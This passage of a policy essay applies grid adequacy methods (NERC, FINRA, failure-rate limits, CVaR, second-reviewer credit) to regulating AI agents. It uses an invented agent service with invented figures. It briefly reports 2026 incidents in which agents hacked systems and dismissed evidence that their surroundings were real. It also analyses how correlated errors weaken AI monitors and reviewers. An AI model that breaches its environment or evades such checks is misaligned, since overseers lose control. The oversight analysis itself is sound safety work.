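### Copying NERC

Christopher Covino argued for a NERC for AI in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, after a faulty CrowdStrike software update disrupted airlines in 2024. Covino objected that US policy put obligations on the banks and hospitals that use AI but not on its developers. A conventional regulator would probably fail in Congress, but developers might accept self-regulation as the lesser evil. They had already made safety commitments and set up an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which could become a standards body. Covino acknowledged the risk of lax standards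 and industry capture, and wanted a technically competent agency to supervise the body and civil society to have a say.

The proposal leaves out adequacy. A body with NERC's powers could write rules on testing, security and incident reports. But if Congress copied section 215 closely, the body could not set the AI counterpart of an adequacy standard, a limit on how many severe failures are acceptable. Someone else would have to set that limit, as the states do for grid adequacy.

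### Copying FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* how the idea of an AI version spread quickly in 2026. Thomas proposed one in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an industry-funded body in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

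Thomas argues for a private body mainly on practical grounds. Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, which Congress will not pay civil servants, and a private body can write technical rules faster than an agency. Thomas also thinks such a body would be harder for a president to control, because only its own board could remove board members. Without such a body in 2026, the government improvised. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted them after informal negotiations.

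To guard against capture, Thomas would give independent governors a two- or three-seat majority, much as FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The supervising agency would also have more power than FERC has over NERC. FERC can order NERC to propose a rule on a given subject but can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. Under Thomas's plan, the agency could write the rule itself in that case.

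The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an argument that this arrangement would not last. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman described government power over the stock exchanges as a shotgun kept behind the door, but in 1975 Congress greatly expanded the SEC's role. An AI body that could block a model's release would attract similar federal control. The Constitution also limits how much coercive power Congress can give a private organisation. Strict federal supervision would satisfy the courts but bring back the delays that self-regulation is supposed to avoid.

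Cato's alternative is to have several specialised bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biology, and to leave decisions to penalise or exclude a company to government. This would keep the most coercive powers in public hands, but it could leave gaps. The 2026 agent incidents involved both hacking and models dismissing evidence that their surroundings were real, and a cybersecurity body might have tested only the hacking.

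Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, are more worried about industry funding, which they compare with the credit-rating system before 2008, in which the issuers of securities paid for their own ratings. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining "safe". Thomas's levy on computing providers would weaken any single developer's influence over the budget, but the money would still come from the AI industry.

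ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from August 2026, rejects self-regulation altogether. Developers would advise on standards, but the government would set them and could never lower the level of safety from one cycle to the next. Examiners would check whether a developer follows its published safety framework, and private verifiers might eventually do some of this work. Examiners would also check whether the framework is good enough, a judgement ARI would always leave to government. This division is similar to the grid's, where public officials decide what level of adequacy to pay for. ARI's plan depends on the government hiring experts that Thomas doubts it can afford.

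The three main AI bills in Congress would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by early that month.

### What existing AI laws require

Three state laws, one European law and one voluntary agreement now cover the largest AI developers in some way. None of them sets a maximum failure rate or a limit on the tail. Their numbers are mostly deadlines and fines:

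| Law or agreement | Status | What it requires | Numbers it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | 15 days to report an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | 72 hours to report an incident; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
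| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | One audit a year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Commission able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal safety teams, outside auditors | Teams and auditors in place by 31 December 2026 |

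*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) give the details of the state laws. The Next Web (August 2026) describes the European Commission's new powers. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports the deadlines for the six companies in the Accord. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

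SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In grid terms, this threshold is part of a metric because it identifies the events to count, but the law sets no limit on how likely such an event may be.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk and explain which ones they will accept. Each developer chooses its own tiers, so two developers could both comply while accepting very different risks.

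ARI makes the same objection to the state laws, which require developers to publish safety frameworks but do not guarantee that the frameworks are adequate. Audits may not solve this, because an auditor who checks only whether a developer kept its promises would pass one that had promised very little.

Incident reports count failures but not tasks, a weakness they share with OpenAI's published list of misbehaving agents. NERC's database avoids this by also covering the plants that kept running. Reporting deadlines help only once somebody has noticed the problem. Anthropic's incident of January 2026 went unrecognised for about seven months, far longer than the difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline.

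### Pricing a failure

When grid planners argue about how much reliability to buy, they compare the cost of extra capacity with the value of lost load, the price customers put on a megawatt-hour they would otherwise lose. A megawatt of perfectly reliable capacity saves one megawatt-hour in every hour of shortage, so by this method planners stop adding capacity when

hours of shortage per year = yearly cost of a megawatt ÷ value of lost load

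PJM's capacity price for 2028/29, $325 per megawatt-day, comes to about $119,000 per megawatt per year. At the Texas value of $35,000 per megawatt-hour, the best level of reliability would be about 3.4 hours of shortage a year. The one-day-in-ten-years rule typically allows only 0.1 to 0.3 hours. For this formula to justify that rule, customers would have to value a lost megawatt-hour at roughly $400,000 to $1.2 million. The calculation mixes prices from two markets, but that can't easily explain a gap of more than tenfold.

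Ohio's commission raised this problem in 2011, saying that no analysis had shown that the rule struck a reasonable balance between the cost of reserves and the value of avoiding shortages. FERC upheld the criterion, the best known in grid reliability, without a cost calculation. It said it did not have to find the criterion economically efficient, only "just and reasonable".

Industrial consumers in Texas pointed out that the value of lost load may also be higher in a long outage or extreme weather. Macey and colleagues cite the Texas Comptroller's estimate that the 2021 storm cost $80 billion to $130 billion and killed at least 210 people. Customers went without 990,000 megawatt-hours, so the cost comes to $81,000 to $131,000 per megawatt-hour, two to four times the Texas value. Some of this damage would have happened even if the power had stayed on, so the comparison overstates the gap.

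The calculation is harder for AI because the people harmed by failures are often not the ones paying for reliability. Most electricity customers both pay for reliability and suffer from outages, so planners can ask them how much they would pay to avoid outages. The organisations whose systems AI models entered in 2026 had no say in how carefully the developers tested those models.

In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs an AI developer $500,000 a year and prevents ten severe failures a year, or $50,000 per failure. Each failure would cost the developer's customer $5,000 and an outside company $100,000. The safeguard is well worth buying if everyone's losses count, but a developer that considers only its customers' losses would reject it. If the developer bought it and raised prices, it might lose business to a rival that hadn't. A common standard would remove that disadvantage, though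 the companies would still argue about the outside company's $100,000 loss.

They would also have to agree on how to compare different harms. Power shortfalls can all be measured in megawatt-hours, even though customers value electricity differently, but a regulator has no common unit for a deleted database, a wrong medical answer and help with a weapon. It could set a separate limit for each kind of harm, as Texas does for the frequency, duration and magnitude of outages, but it would need evidence for each limit.

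That evidence is still weak. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science for assessing the most advanced models. Benchmarks stop distinguishing good models from better ones, evaluators leave uncertainty out of their results, and a certificate goes out of date when the model changes. Nguyen and colleagues would first certify developers' testing processes and continuous monitoring, and describe early results as provisional. This order is sensible, but customers can't infer how often an agent fails from a certified process.

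In the 2011 case, NERC defended the one-day-in-ten-years criterion by citing experience, saying that reserves that met it had supplied customers even in extreme conditions. AI regulators have no comparable record for any failure rate they might choose.

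## An adequacy-style report for an AI agent

An invented AI service, with invented figures, can illustrate what a report modelled on grid practice might contain. A company's agents handle one million customer tasks a day, such as changing orders and issuing refunds. Some tasks fail in ways that a person has to correct, and staff can correct 500 of these failures a day. The failures correspond to electricity demand and the staff to power plants, so the service has a shortfall on any day with more than 500 failures.

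### Two agents with the same average

The company is choosing between two agents. Each fails on an average of 100 tasks a day, or one in 10,000. Agent A's failures are independent, so its daily count has a standard deviation of about 10. Agent B fails on 10 tasks a day on 99 days out of 100 and on 9,010 tasks on the remaining day. The bad day might happen because a supplier has changed a data format and every copy of the agent misreads it.

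| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per day | 100 | 100 |
| Days with a shortfall, per year | Almost none | 3.65 |
| Failures left uncorrected, per year | Almost none | About 31,000 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of days | About 127 | 9,010 |

Agent A would have a shortfall only on a day when its failures were at least 40 standard deviations above the mean. Agent B's uncorrected failures come to 3.65 × (9,010 − 500), or about 31,062. This count is analogous to expected unserved energy (EUE) on a power grid.

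The last row is conditional value at risk (CVaR), and a report has to state the share of days it covers. For the worst 5% of days, B's figure drops to 1,810. Dent, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) warn in *Resource Adequacy and Capacity Procurement* that CVaR values for different shares are not directly comparable, even though they have the same units.

A 30-day trial could easily make the wrong agent look better. It has a 74% chance of containing no bad day, in which case B would look ten times as reliable as A. Doubling the staff wouldn't help much, because B would still have 3.65 days of shortfall and about 29,000 uncorrected failures a year.

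### The specimen report

Suppose the company chooses B because it is cheaper, and automatically pauses the agents for the rest of the day once 1,500 tasks have failed. Staff work through any backlog on later days, when they have time for about 490 extra corrections. The company's report needs a metric, a risk measure and a standard, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from one another. The limits below take the same form as the Texas rule, including its exceedance tolerances.

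| Illustration: agent B over one year | Limit | Without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency: average number of days with a shortfall | At most 1 | 3.65 (fails) | 3.65 (fails) |
| Duration: time to clear a backlog | At most 7 days; 1% of simulated years may break this | Broken in 97% of years (fails) | Broken in 0.4% of years (passes) |
| Magnitude: largest backlog | At most 2,000 failures; 1% of simulated years may break this | Broken in 97% of years (fails) | Broken in 0.2% of years (passes) |
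| Failures not corrected the same day | No limit | 31,000 | 3,650 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of days | No limit | 9,010 | 1,500 |
| Tasks refused during pauses | No limit | 0 | 3 million |

The service fails its own standard. The pause keeps the backlog small and short, but it doesn't make bad days less frequent. To meet the standard, the company would have to find and remove their cause. If failures arrive evenly through a bad day, the pause also takes the service offline for about 20 hours. The report therefore includes the number of refused tasks, just as a measure of Waymo's fleet would have to include hours of withdrawn service.

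The company would publish its assumptions before the results, as ERCOT has to, so that outsiders could challenge them:

| Assumption | Value in the illustration | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How often bad days occur | 1 day in 100, based on one bad day in 90 days of records | The same records are consistent with anything from 0.1 to 22 days of shortfall a year |
| Whether bad days are related | They are unrelated | If they came in runs of three, the service would break the duration and magnitude limits in about 70% of years, even with the pause |
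| How soon staff learn of a failure | At once | Failures that nobody has noticed can't trigger the pause |
| How many failures staff can correct | 500 a day | The event that causes the failures may also disable the staff's own tools |
| Which system the report covers | One model version, with its usual tools and safeguards | An update could make the results out of date |
| Which harms the report leaves out | Any that staff can't reverse | A passing result says nothing about these |

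The second assumption is easy to overlook because bad days that come in runs of three still average 3.65 a year. However, each run builds a backlog of 3,000 failures that takes ten days to clear.

Dent and colleagues would add charts to such a report. In their model of the British grid, CVaR rose only modestly as wind capacity grew and did not show the most striking change in the pattern of risk. A chart of agent B's daily failures would show a tall cluster at 10 and a tiny one at 9,010, which a manager could understand without knowing what CVaR means.

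### Credit for a second reviewer

The company could also reduce failures by having an AI model check each action before it takes effect, and then by adding a second reviewer. Effective load carrying capability (ELCC), the grid's measure of what a new plant adds, suggests a way to value the second reviewer. Its value would be the amount of extra work the agent could take on before as many errors got through as with one reviewer.

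The answer depends on how often both reviewers miss the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers. Each model picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

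Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p = 8% of faulty actions, and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.56. Then

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) = 0.0064 + 0.0412 ≈ 4.8%

If the agents attempt 1,000 faulty actions a day, one reviewer lets 80 through. Adding the second reviewer reduces this to 48, whereas adding an independent one would reduce it to about 6. The workload could then grow to 1.68 times its original size before 80 faulty actions a day got through again, or to 12.5 times with an independent second reviewer.

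The second reviewer catches 92% of errors alone but only about 40% of those the first one misses, so it should get the same credit as an independent reviewer with a 40% catch rate. Given the margin of error on the correlation, this figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 53%. Choosing the better of two answers is also a different task from stopping a harmful action, so the company would need to measure how much the reviewers' misses overlap on its own agents' failures.

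Buying the second reviewer from another developer may not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, and 0.40 between three of Google's. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, but small models make many more errors. A vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more varied panel of eleven. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and also found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

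Larger panels add surprisingly little. A standard formula converts n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between the judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong at once on 5.1% of the questions. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

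Other tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

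The closest match to a capacity credit comes from software. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had models write several versions of the same program and combined the versions' outputs by voting. Groups of three and five versions achieved 43% and 44% of the reliability gain expected if the versions had failed independently. Groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%.

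Voting among several programs can be worthwhile even if it prevents only some failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of human programmers. In a million tests, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. Voting among three programs still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios had none. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a clearer specification might prevent them.

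A different kind of check may earn more credit than another model. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) planted faults in 140 data items. A program that applied rules from the data's documentation flagged 92 of them, and an AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if the two were independent. When the same AI auditor read general-purpose code, it caught 10.7% of the defects in one reading but only 30% in eight, whereas eight independent readings would have caught about 60%.

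Rule-based checks also miss some kinds of errors. In another of Dong's tests, a program that traced each reported number to its source missed all 25 results that were wrong in the same way in every file, while the AI auditor flagged 23 of them.

Changing the model can help too, though the evidence is thinner. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that two reviews by one model caught 64 of 150 planted errors, while one review by that model and one by another caught 85. Two reviews by the second model caught almost as many as the mixed pair, so the second model's greater ability may explain much of the gain. Song also couldn't check some of the older records against the models' raw output.

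The arithmetic of shared causes is harshest when each safeguard is very good. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance q_c that one cause defeats both barriers from their independent failure rates, q₁ and q₂:

chance that both fail = q_c + (1 − q_c) × q₁ × q₂

If two barriers each fail independently once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million. If a shared cause also disables both once in 10,000 times, the combined failure rate rises to about 101 in a million, nearly all of it from the shared cause. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same concern about relying on several alignment methods, since layers of protection fail together when their weaknesses coincide.

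A single correlation figure can also be falsely reassuring. When Hossain and colleagues altered their data so that one group of judges tended to fail together, the correlation among all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though majority decisions became less reliable. The specimen report should therefore give the number of errors of each type that both reviewers missed.

### A short record and a changing model

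Agent B would have to run for about 300 days to have a 95% chance of at least one bad day. Grid planners have decades of weather records, but AI developers replace models within months, so the next version might arrive before the company saw a bad day.

Some of the record can stay useful after the model is replaced. A supplier's format change, a database outage or a holiday rush originates outside the agent, as weather does for a power plant. The company could save the conditions of each bad day and replay them with every new version, much as PJM reuses past cold days. It could keep its estimates of how often those conditions occur and measure only how the new model responds to them. But a new model may fail in conditions that earlier models handled well, and the saved bad days wouldn't include those.

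A short record is even less useful for rarer harms. At a million tasks a day, a harm with a one-in-a-billion chance per task has about a 31% chance of occurring within a year, so a full year of records would probably not contain it. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), many consequential events, such as the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon, are especially hard to quantify.

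### Harms that have never happened

A frequency limit is unsuitable for harms that nobody would accept even once. An average of one event in ten years may be tolerable for a few hours of rotating power cuts, but not for mass deaths.

It may also be impossible to estimate how often such harms will occur. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues this about human extinction. Forecasters can base a probability on similar past events or on a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but extinction by AI has no precedent and no comparable theory. They must therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasting experts.

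A good track record doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. They object to using such numbers in public policy, and their objection is much weaker against failure rates that a company can measure, such as agent A's.

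For the other harms, a company can test scenarios and argue for safety from the system's design. A scenario test might give the agent a stolen password and see what it does. This requires no estimate of how often passwords are stolen. A safety argument might be that the agent can't delete customer records because its account lacks permission. This would cover causes that nobody has thought of, provided the permission settings are correct. But a premise like that can be false, as in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, where the test environments were supposed to be isolated from the internet and weren't. Scenario tests should therefore include cases where each premise of the safety argument is false.

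Safety arguments still partly depend on probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that overall confidence can fall towards zero when an argument needs many independent claims to be true. With 20 such claims, each 95% certain, overall confidence is 36%. The probabilities of the individual claims often rest on subjective judgement too, so dividing an argument into claims doesn't solve the original problem.

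*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues for stating risk estimates as numbers, because people who call a risk "negligible" are already making a forecast, but using a word that others will interpret differently, and everyone who decides what to worry about relies on some implicit model. Numerical estimates also show how opinion changes. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. This is good evidence that forecasting can work for wars a few months ahead, but weak evidence that it can work for events without precedent.

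The reply is right that a decision implies a probability. If a company counts everyone's losses, not just its own, and declines to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would prevent a $100 billion disaster, it is acting as though the chance of the disaster were below one in 10,000. It could publish that threshold instead of an estimate. Readers whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 might still agree on whether the chance is above or below one in 10,000. If they don't, the report would at least show what they disagree about.

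### Adequacy and resilience

Grid engineers call part of this problem resilience. *Fundamentals of Resource Adequacy for Modern Power Systems* (Denholm, 2025) describes adequacy as how well a system performs across all potential conditions, and resilience as how extensive the damage is in extreme ones. A resilient system also recovers well. Extreme weather makes the two harder to separate.

The company can measure some parts of resilience without knowing how often disasters occur. Its agents handle about 700 tasks a minute. A faulty update that made every action wrong would cause about 21,000 faulty actions if it took 30 minutes to pause the agents, and about 3,500 if it took five. The company could introduce such a fault in a realistic copy of the service and report how long staff took to notice it, stop the agents and restore the data. The result would depend on how realistic the drill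 was, and a fault that also misled the monitors might go unnoticed for much longer.

The specimen report would therefore have a second part for rare or unprecedented events, with drill results instead of yearly frequencies. The first part would cover bad days that recur often enough to be counted. Resilience depends on recovery, though, and some actions can't be undone. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't recall confidential records that an agent has published. For irreversible actions, the company would have to deny the agent permission or require a person's approval each time.
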